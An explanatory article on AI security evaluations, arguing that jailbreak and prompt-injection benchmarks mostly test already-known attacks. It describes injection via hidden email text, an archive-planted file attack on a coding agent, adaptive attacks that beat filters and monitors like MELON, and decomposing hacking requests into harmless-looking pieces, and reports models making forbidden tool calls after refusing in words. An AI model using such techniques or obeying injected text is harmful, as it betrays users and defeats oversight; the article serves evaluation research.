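# Fighting the last war in AI security evaluations and threat modeling

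## What does "fighting the last war" mean in AI security testing?

AI security testing means attacking an AI system, or replaying recorded attacks against it, to find out how easily someone could make it misbehave. Developers run these tests before a release and often publish the scores. Critics say the tests are "fighting the last war" because they are mostly built from known attacks, so a good score may show only that the system can resist those attacks.

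A case from the summer of 2026 shows what the critics mean. The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, a program in which its Claude models write and run software on a user's computer. In August it made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode an automated check, rather than the user, decides whether each action is safe enough to run. Anthropic had commissioned a test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which built 72 scenarios with malicious instructions placed in material the model reads, and ran each one ten times. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode, including Claude Opus 5.

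Twenty days after that announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time. Rehberger got Claude to download and unpack an archive, then run ordinary code that loaded a file planted in the archive without Claude noticing. In a few runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command.

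Trajectory Labs withheld its test scenarios from Anthropic, and the attacks were new to every model it tested. But they all worked by inserting an instruction for the model. In Rehberger's attack, the model never follows a malicious instruction, as a reader pointed out and Willison conceded. More scenarios of the same kind would not have revealed Rehberger's attack.

### The saying and the charge

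The saying is that generals always prepare to fight the last war. O'Toole (2026), in *Proverb Origin*, traces versions of it back to 1919 and credits no single author. Haeghebaert (2020) connects it with the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The saying is a little unfair to generals because, as an essay in the magazine American Heritage points out, the lessons of the last war probably still hold as long as weapons stay the same.

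In AI security testing, "fighting the last war" is the criticism that tests draw only on attacks known when they are built, while attackers choose theirs later. An attacker also often knows something about the defense and needs only one attack to succeed. A typical test score estimates the average success rate of the known attacks, but the system's owner would rather know something closer to the highest success rate of any attack someone could try. That maximum is at least as high as the average for known attacks, because it covers those attacks too. Apart from sampling error, the score is therefore a lower bound on the danger, and even a score of zero sets no upper bound.

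*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a position paper on attack scores, distinguishes descriptive claims from inferential ones. "None of these 720 attempts succeeded" is a descriptive claim. Inferring from it that attackers will not get through requires a separate argument that the untested attacks resemble the tested ones.

How much it matters that a security test relies on old attacks depends on who is attacking. A test built from last year's attacks is a good test against people who copy them. Microsoft's red team reports from its own operations that basic techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that hand-written attacks circulate on online forums far more widely than mathematically optimized ones (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*).

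### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI model that reads and summarizes their email, searches old messages and sends replies. The model is an *agent* because it acts through tools, in this case the search and send functions.

A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose an employee asks the assistant for a convincing fraud letter and it declines, so the employee asks for the same letter as a scene in a play. The second request is a jailbreak if the assistant then writes the letter. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes with the form of the request even though the harmful intent stays the same.

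A *prompt injection* is an instruction that overrides the model's real orders, often hidden in material the model reads. The attacker is usually someone other than the user. For example, a stranger sends an email containing invisible text that tells the assistant to forward recent internal messages, and the assistant obeys as if its user had asked. Anthropic gives nearly the same example in the system card (a published safety report) for Claude Opus 5. The US standards agency NIST also calls such attacks "agent hijacking".

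A *threat model* is a description of what the owner wants to protect, from whom, what the attacker can see and change, and which outcomes count as failure. For the email assistant, the owner might want to protect the contents of the mailbox from outsiders who can put any text into an email but cannot log in. Failure would mean that a message goes to an address the user did not choose. This is a reasonable first draft, but it leaves out attachments and the employee with the fraud letter.

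*Red teaming* means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses, as when the company pays specialists to send hostile mail to its own assistant. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns against treating the result as a guarantee, since failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that none exists.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two measures can give very different results. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card reports a test in which an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, about a third. An attacker who can send the assistant only one email faces odds like the first figure, while being able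 to keep sending emails brings the odds closer to the second.

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events that a detector flags. A filter that flags 3 of every 100 harmless emails has a false positive rate of 3%. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on the *base rate*, the share of all events that are attacks. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, this filter raises about 300 false alarms for every attack it receives.

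### Three degrees of novelty

A *novel attack* is an attack absent from the defender's data. That can mean very different things, depending on what is absent. Suppose the only attack the company has on file is an email containing hidden instructions, in plain English, for the assistant to forward this month's invoices to an outside address.

The smallest change an attacker can make is to send the same instruction in other words, or in Chinese. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tests this kind of change alone by keeping the intent of each harmful request fixed and sending it in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Even such a test can easily cover less variety than it appears to. Three of the four rewrites came from the same translation process,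 which, according to the paper, accounts for part of the correlation among them.

A new technique is a different trick that exploits the same weakness by the same route. For example, the model still mistakes text in an email for instructions, but the text is now encoded or split across several messages that each look innocent. New techniques can appear without any attacker having a new idea. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models often understand encodings that smaller ones do not, such as base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. An assistant that moves to a larger model may therefore start to understand encoded instructions that it previously could not.

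A new class of attack exploits a different weakness or takes a different route. For example, a user receives an email with an archive of spreadsheets attached and no hidden text. The user asks the assistant, which can now also run code, to add up the figures. The assistant unpacks the archive and runs a normal script, which loads a file the attacker put in the archive. This is Rehberger's attack adapted to email. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would miss it, however well the filter handles paraphrase and encoding, because the email contains no such instructions.

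An attack counts as new here if it is new to the defender. Planting a file where a program will load it by mistake is an old trick against ordinary software, and it was new only in relation to a test made up of injected instructions. It can also be hard to tell a new technique from a new class of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused when they typed a request for help with illegal activity, but often complied when they overlaid the malicious instructions on an image. Someone who groups all such attacks as "jailbreaks" would call this a new technique, but under the definition used here it is a new class, because the request came through a different input, where the safety training was weaker.

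### Kinds of test, kinds of detector

A *static test* replays a fixed set of attacks against every system. It takes few resources, is repeatable, and allows comparison between systems. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker adjusts the attack to the particular defense, usually over many attempts. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares the two on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a model that handles tasks such as banking for a user. With a filter called PIGuard in front of the model, the static attack succeeded in 0.0% of cases and the adaptive attack in 8.2%. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary work that the model completed with no attack under way from 89.5% to 54.4%.

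An attack can be unseen without being adaptive. Trajectory Labs ran attacks against newer models that had been optimized against an older one, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to Opus 5, but nobody had adapted them to that model or to auto mode. Adaptive tests are less likely to understate the risk in this way and, if anything, overstate it. Anthropic calls the threat model behind its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker seldom gets to practice on the exact target and risks detection with every try.

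Defenses that detect attacks divide in a similar way, and both types come from conventional cybersecurity, where they have been used for decades. *Signature-based detection* flags activity that matches a description of a known attack. For the email assistant, that description could be a list of phrases from earlier injections. *Anomaly detection* flags activity that departs from a learned profile of normal behavior. If the assistant has never sent more than five messages in an hour and now sends two hundred, the detector raises an alarm without identifying the cause. It may also raise a false alarm when the user has a legitimate reason to send many messages, such as inviting the whole company to a party.

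### Three separate claims

People who say that AI security is fighting the last war may mean any of three things, and each can be true without the others.

"Fighting the last war" can mean that a test's contents are out of date, and the test's own documentation sometimes confirms this. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, states that version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark uses public, widely known attacks. A speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, complains that existing agent benchmarks set the behaviors in advance and use attacks that do not adapt. Old attacks can still work, so age alone does not make a test useless. If age were the only problem, adding newer attacks would fix it, and MLCommons plans to do so in regular updates.

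Another is that defenses overfit to the tests, learning the test items or their style instead of what makes a request harmful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, a model that screens requests sent to another model, had an accuracy of 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from published collections but 33.8% on 145 prompts that the researchers wrote. Overfitting may explain some of the drop, but so may the change in technique, because the published prompts were openly harmful while the new ones hid the harm behind a professional pretext. Testing the model on new, openly harmful prompts would have separated the two explanations.

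Some evidence points the other way. The AI safety firm Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had beaten auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A check that had only memorized Apollo's examples should not have improved like that. But both sets of attacks came from the same Apollo project, and the result is little evidence of how the check would handle a new class of attack.

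The last claim is that threat models omit whole routes of attack, which testers never thought to test. Most safety tests check whether a model refuses in words. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still refuse when they can act. Five openly available models received matched harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools, such as one that retrieves patient records. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call when it had tools. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the two versions differed somewhat in wording as well as in access to tools.

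Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, dealt with that objection by including requests that state only a goal in their tests of six leading models of the time. In some runs, a model declined in its written answer but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs, even though the models were instructed to check first that each action was authorized. A chat-only test would miss all 219 calls because it gives the model no tools, even if the test were new and completely secret and the defense were not overfitted at all.

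## Do today's AI security tests mostly contain attacks that are already public?

Jailbreak tests mostly use techniques that are already public. The people who build the large test suites openly take these techniques from papers, practitioners' reports and online communities. But they often keep the exact wording of the test items secret, and at least one big developer now also runs automated attackers that write their own prompts.

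### How a suite comes together

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) documents nearly every choice behind the test suite that MLCommons published in October 2026, so the suite is a good example to follow from start to finish.

The builders took their harmful goals from about 12,000 public practice prompts in AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, which contains undisguised harmful requests. They tested these prompts on twelve AI systems and kept the ones that drew at least two unsafe answers, favoring those that most systems still handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts in each of eleven hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy, for a total of 264 "seed" prompts. They preferred short, direct requests that are easy to rewrite.

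The builders sorted known jailbreak techniques into eight categories by how they work and implemented at least one kind from each, without inventing any of their own. They tried each technique in several configurations on about fifteen spare prompts, against three older models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B), and kept the configurations that succeeded most often.

The test then gives each system every seed, both unchanged and in several versions disguised with different jailbreaks. The builders used download counts to choose ten open-weight systems, meaning models whose files anyone can download. They lost two when the hosting company changed its offering, and the other eight completed the test.

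A group of AI models grades each answer on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. In most categories, an answer with a top score on either counts as unsafe. The builders implemented twelve attacks but analyzed only eleven, because the grader could not handle the twelfth.

MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each system, and results by hazard and by attack category pooled across all systems. It withholds the disguised prompts and the names of the attacks. A developer who wanted to train against the suite would know that everything in it came from public sources but would have to guess which ones.

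Each test in the suite consists of one typed message and one typed answer. The suite leaves out longer conversations, images and agents that use tools, so it doesn't test for prompt injection through an email or for Rehberger's attack on Claude Code. Leaving out longer conversations may by itself be a large omission. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, and found that jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn scenarios.

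### What the known attacks achieved

Known attacks still work, since 11.08% of the eight systems' answers to the plain prompts were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of their answers to the disguised ones. The biggest increases came in categories where the systems had refused most reliably. For violent crime the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, though the first figure is only three unsafe answers out of 192. Role-play and template attacks succeeded most often, at 35.7%, while encodings and small changes to the text stayed below 15%. The three smallest systems did much worse than the rest, with their rate of unsafe answers rising by about 21 percentage points on average.

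All of these figures are uncertain because the grader makes mistakes. On a set of answers that people had labeled, it marked 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe and 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe. These error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the grader would then have marked at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, and it marked only 18.65%. The labeled answers were probably harder to judge than most, so the size of the error in the headline figures is unknown.

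Three systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations but say they cannot tell from their data which are correct. The systems may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised request and answered something harmless. They may also have given harmful answers in an encoded form that the grader failed to decode, or recognized the jailbreak by its form and refused regardless of the request it contained.

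The last possibility matters most here. A system that has learned what published jailbreaks look like would do very well on a suite of published jailbreaks, but its score would be little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar disguise. A fairly simple check is to put harmless requests into the same disguises and count the refusals. MLCommons says it may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future work.

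### How old the attacks are

Later public jailbreak suites followed the pattern of HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024. HarmBench provided a common framework for comparing automated attack methods. JailbreakBench added a fixed list of harmful behaviors and a request that contributors publish their attack files. AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests prompt injection on agents that carry out simulated tasks.

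HarmBench appeared in February 2024 and included several well-known attack methods from the year before. The table gives the lag for four of them. The true lag is shorter for any method that another public suite adopted sooner.

| Attack technique | First published | Entered HarmBench | Lag | Age in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: add a computer-optimized string to the request | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months | 39 months |
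| PAIR: an attacker model rewrites the request after each refusal | October 2023 | February 2024 | 4 months | 36 months |
| AutoDAN: breed and select prompts over many generations | October 2023 | February 2024 | 4 months | 36 months |
| TAP: explore many rewrites as branches of a tree | December 2023 | February 2024 | 2 months | 34 months |

So a published technique can enter a suite within months and may then stay for years. MLCommons does not reveal whether its suite uses any of these four, but Maple and colleagues say that some of their attacks are several years old. They could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers, and one reason they suggest is that newer models are less susceptible.

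The table also measures time only from publication. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* that people often discover weaknesses through public incidents rather than through tests before release. In those cases, users encountered the attack before any test suite included it.

The age of a technique matters less if testers run it afresh. PAIR is a procedure for writing prompts, so running it against a current model produces text that wasn't in the model's training data. But current models may well have been trained on a file of prompts that PAIR produced in 2023. The Italian research institute AI4I found a similar gap when it attacked two Claude models in June 2026. Static obfuscation, meaning fixed tricks for disguising the text, had almost stopped working, while the strongest adaptive search broke Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of harmful goals and Claude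 Fable 5 on 6.1% (AI4I, 2026).

Fixed lists of attacks are therefore becoming less useful for telling leading models apart. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the AI testing center within NIST, names growing robustness to known static attacks as a key difficulty for benchmarks. One response has been to gather new attacks in public competitions. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition that CAISI helped to analyze. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

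Other successors change the test itself. WASP moves prompt injection from AgentDojo's simulated tasks to web browsing, and it counts attacks that only distract the agent separately from those that achieve the attacker's goal. JBDistill generates new jailbreak prompts for each round, so that old ones are no longer useful for training.

### What the developers' own reports rest on

Developers publish a system card with each major model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, dates from September and separates the sources of its attacks unusually clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these results for prompt injection, all without the extra filters that Anthropic uses against injections in its products:

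| Where the attacks come from | Test | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions | 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | 0.1% with one attempt, 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Fixed attacks from a private set | 110 browser scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Automated attacker, older version | 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
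| Automated attacker, newer version | The same 40 coding scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |

The scenarios differ from test to test, so most of these rows can't be strictly compared. The last two can, because only the attacker changed. Gray Swan trained the newer attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose sixfold. The ranking of the models changed too. Claude Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, with 2.68% of attempts succeeding, but much worse against the newer one, with 90.93%.

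Fable 5.1 hands requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the last row went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 56.87% is therefore a fair measure of the product as tested, but not of the new model. Injection filters brought that figure down to 12.80%.

The automated attacker is also less adaptive than it sounds. Gray Swan trained the older version on these same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against the new models without further training. Anthropic presents the newer version of the attacker as a stress test, not as representative of the attackers it expects.

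For jailbreaks aimed at hacking, Anthropic relies more on attackers who can choose their own methods. In one internal test, an attacker model gets 400 calls to Fable 5.1 and can rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards block it. Trajectory Labs, the firm that tested auto mode, also spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. Its testers split the job into pieces that each looked harmless, and in four sessions they got a working attack, each time with help from a second, weaker model. The flaws were old, one of them from 2021, but a test suite that sends one prompt at a time could not have revealed this method.

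OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs, and credits new training techniques. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had already improved its defenses against "universal" jailbreaks that it found through intensive automated red teaming. Those attacks were new when OpenAI found them, but once the defenses cover them, they are known attacks, and repeating them tests only whether the fix still holds.

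Anthropic reports in its card that an attacker with 15 attempts, using the competition attacks, succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any model from another company. Anthropic notes that the other companies' models may or may not have run with additional safeguards. Readers cannot always make such comparisons from the developers' own reports. VentureBeat earlier compared three developers and found that only one published how attack success grows from 1 to 200 attempts, or gave results both with and without safeguards.

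### Why suites look backward

Someone choosing between two models wants both tested against the same attacks, so the attacks must exist before either test begins. Updating the attacks means new results can't be compared with earlier ones. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. The systems, seeds, attacks and grader had all changed between versions, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as an improvement in safety.

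Fresh attacks can also make comparisons between models unfair. People in a competition tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, so those models tend to do worse when testers replay the attacks later. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets in the competitions, which has removed some older models from its chart.

The need for reproducible results also favors public attacks. When a suite's prompts and grader are open, other researchers can check a surprising score, and JailbreakBench makes this openness a condition for submissions. But developers can then train on the prompts, or tune a model's answers to score well with the grader, without making the model any safer. They may also train on the prompts by accident, since models learn from huge amounts of web text. BenchRisk, a study of how benchmarks fail, found that most public benchmarks have almost no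 useful life. MLCommons keeps its disguised prompts secret, which protects the test but means outsiders must rely on the reviewers it gives access to. Its seed prompts still come from a public set, though it plans to move to a private one.

Grading is a less obvious reason that tests mostly contain public attacks. A grader needs human-labeled examples, which exist only for attacks that someone has already run. MLCommons added two attacks after freezing its labeled set, so the set has no examples of either. It also dropped one attack from the analysis, which left the published results with no attacks in the category that covers deceptive framing of content. A new kind of attack would probably be even harder to grade, because the responses it produces might not resemble any the grader had seen.

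Publishing attacks is also risky. An attack that has circulated for two years gives criminals little they don't already have, but a new one that works on open-weight models is more dangerous because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. MLCommons treats every release as irreversible and judges it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. This rule is sensible, and it favors old techniques, broad categories and pooled results. The same caution, together with the grader's errors, kept MLCommons from publishing how each system did on each hazard, which a buyer might most want to know.

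A careful test builder might still start with published attacks because they are easy to obtain, their history is known, and a system that fails against them is vulnerable regardless of how it handles other attacks. The builder can also keep some attacks private or replace them regularly.

### Tests of hacking ability

Many tests of how well AI models can hack also start from software flaws that someone has already found and fixed, and models have been outgrowing them quickly. The strongest claim comes from David Slater, who has a product to sell as co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin. He says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless".

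Anthropic's results support a milder version of this. The company stopped reporting CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws, because its models had saturated it. In another test, the restricted model Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes from Firefox 147 into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials, though without some of the browser's usual defenses. A third test, in which the model must find flaws in fully patched software, is not yet saturated. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 reached the highest grade in that test on 17 targets, out of roughly 830 entry points into the software.

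Training on old test items makes a model look safer than it is if it learned the attacks in a security test, but more dangerous than it is if it learned the solutions in a hacking test. Once the model reaches the maximum score on a hacking test, the test can't measure further gains in skill and may instead understate the danger.

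## What does a good score on known attacks say about unseen ones?

A defense that blocks known attacks will often block close variants of them. Its score is weaker evidence about attacks from other sources. Several defenses that blocked nearly all known attacks failed almost completely once attackers could adapt to them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave the clearest demonstration. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve existing defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team reached rates above 90% against most of the defenses.

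### Twelve defenses and four ways to attack them

Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to give it extra attention. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. RPO adds a passage that its developers optimized against earlier jailbreaks.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it.

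All the attacks follow the same loop: propose an attack, run it against the defended system, score the result, and use the score to improve the next proposal. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The gradient method, which they used only on RPO, picks changes to the text by calculating how each would affect the model's output. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacker model reads how the defense works, gets five tries per session, and learns from whatever scored best. In the search method, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing attacks by hand, and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

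The table covers the defenses that the team tested with the search method on AgentDojo, the suite of simulated agent tasks. Each cell gives the share of attacked tasks on which AgentDojo's own fixed attack succeeded, then the share for the search attack.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
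| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a complete model, retrained from Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had reported that the fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time, and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The attack success rate against Spotlighting rose by a similar amount, from 1% to 99%, but the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack.

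Nasr and colleagues tested the other four defenses with other benchmarks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

Contestants and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each of them, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Most individual submissions still failed. MELON cut the share that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%, so it would have looked successful to someone who checked only the average submission.

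### What the gap does and does not show

GPT-5 Mini scored 0% on the static test in all eight rows of the table, but the search attack succeeded on 47% to 81% of tasks, depending on the setup. Testers could not use the static scores to tell which setups were more vulnerable to the search attack.

The static scores were somewhat informative, since GPT-5 Mini was also the hardest of the three models to break in every row. MetaSecAlign's low static scores were much less informative. Retraining cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% on the original Llama model to 5%, but it cut the search attack's success rate only from 100% to 96%. This is probably because the developers trained MetaSecAlign to resist injections that follow a template, as AgentDojo's fixed attack does. Retraining did slow attackers down, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37, which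 could matter a lot if an attacker can send only a few emails.

The two attacks compared in each cell differ in more than novelty. The fixed attack is a single template, while the search attack gets up to 800 queries and feedback on each one. Against the filters, this feedback includes the detector's confidence score, which few real attackers would see. Some of the increase therefore comes from extra attempts and information. A fairer comparison would give 800 queries to an attack that ignores the defense.

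The results for MELON come closest to separating these effects. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call as the result of an injection in the text. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search attack with no knowledge of how MELON works succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of MELON, the attacker learned to write instructions that apply only when the task is not a summary, and success rose to 95%. So most of the attack's success here came from persistence and feedback, and knowing the defense added 19 percentage points.

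Nasr and colleagues deliberately used existing attack ideas, and they noticed no completely new strategy in what their automated search produced. The search tried encodings, other languages, fake system logs and similar disguises, and it often presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete first. These attacks were new to the defenses in wording or technique, but they belonged to the classes that the defenses were supposed to stop. Failing to stop them is arguably worse news for the developers than failing against a new class would have been. The study therefore provides no evidence about attacks like Rehberger's, which contain no malicious instruction.

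The team did not test defenses in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because that design would have blocked the attacks in most of the scenarios. The models it tested are also more than a year old, and AI4I's adaptive search succeeded far less often against newer Claude models.

Researchers working on image classifiers had already faced this problem. An *adversarial example* is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images. In his 2019 slides *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini warned that a "hold out" set is not an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defenses from leading conferences, even though the developers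 had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all 13. The main exception is training that generates new attacks against the model at every step. According to Nasr and colleagues, it gave meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of change used in training.

### New prompts can also be harder prompts

A simpler way to test the value of old scores is to write new prompts and compare the results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which reported Qwen3Guard-8B's fall from 91.0% to 33.8%, did this with ten screening models. In its summary chart, the models detected 54–91% of 1,300 public prompts and 3–50% of 145 new ones. The results for individual models, which cover nine of the ten, range over 51–91% and 24–51%, respectively.

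These drops may partly reflect how many harmless prompts each set contained. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, and the study counted letting a harmless prompt through as correct. A lax filter would therefore score higher on the public set even if it were equally bad at catching old and new attacks.

The study's totals are enough to recalculate detection rates for harmful prompts alone, although uncertainty about the ten harmless new prompts means the rates for new prompts are ranges. Qwen3Guard-8B still does much worse on new prompts, catching between 29% and 36% of the harmful ones, compared with about 90% of the harmful public ones. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 percentage points disappears, since it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones.

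Part of Qwen3Guard-8B's drop may still come from the professional pretexts in the new prompts, which make some prompts ambiguous. In one, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the vendor database. A real vendor might ask the same thing, so a filter that blocked every such question would be a nuisance.

Results for the public prompts also suggest that a prompt's difficulty matters regardless of its age. The ten models together missed between 8% and 24% of the prompts in the JailbreakBench categories, which were mostly blunt requests. They missed 46% of jailbreaks that people had collected online in 2022 and 2023, even though these were public and years old. The study is good evidence that a high score on a mixed public test can hide serious weaknesses, but it can't show how much of the drop comes from novelty.

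### Holding out whole datasets

A better test keeps the difficulty roughly constant and changes only what the classifier saw in training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts. The classifiers were linear probes, which are used to detect attacks from a language model's internal activity while it processes the prompt.

In ordinary testing, the developer trains a classifier on some prompts from each dataset and tests it on the rest. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the one left out. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 under ordinary testing to 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets, which means the share of pairs the classifier put in the wrong order rose from 0.4%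 to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The drop in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, while on SafeGuard it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The classifier also flagged more harmless text as attacks. When Fomin left Enron's emails out of the training data, it flagged 17.4% of them, compared with 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails. The two kinds of test used somewhat different samples from each dataset, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

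Fomin's explanation is that classifiers partly learn to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time, and most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often answer correctly by recognizing the source, without learning much about attacks. However, the evidence is incomplete. Removing 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the results, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

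Leaving every dataset in a category out of training gives a rough idea of how the classifier handles an unfamiliar type of attack. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1%, with one dataset left out, to 44.6%. But it fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% for jailbreaks, and from 62.3% to 61.6% for injections hidden in other material. The classifier may have learned something that applies across categories. Or datasets with the same label may have so little in common that losing the related ones hardly matters. The results within categories somewhat favor the second explanation, since the same classifier caught 98.9% of the injections in one unfamiliar dataset but had an accuracy of only 63.1% on another.

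Fomin trained new classifiers for these tests, but a company is more likely to download one that is already trained. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested Protect AI's detector and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2 in roughly the way a company would use them. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, then kept that threshold for everything else.

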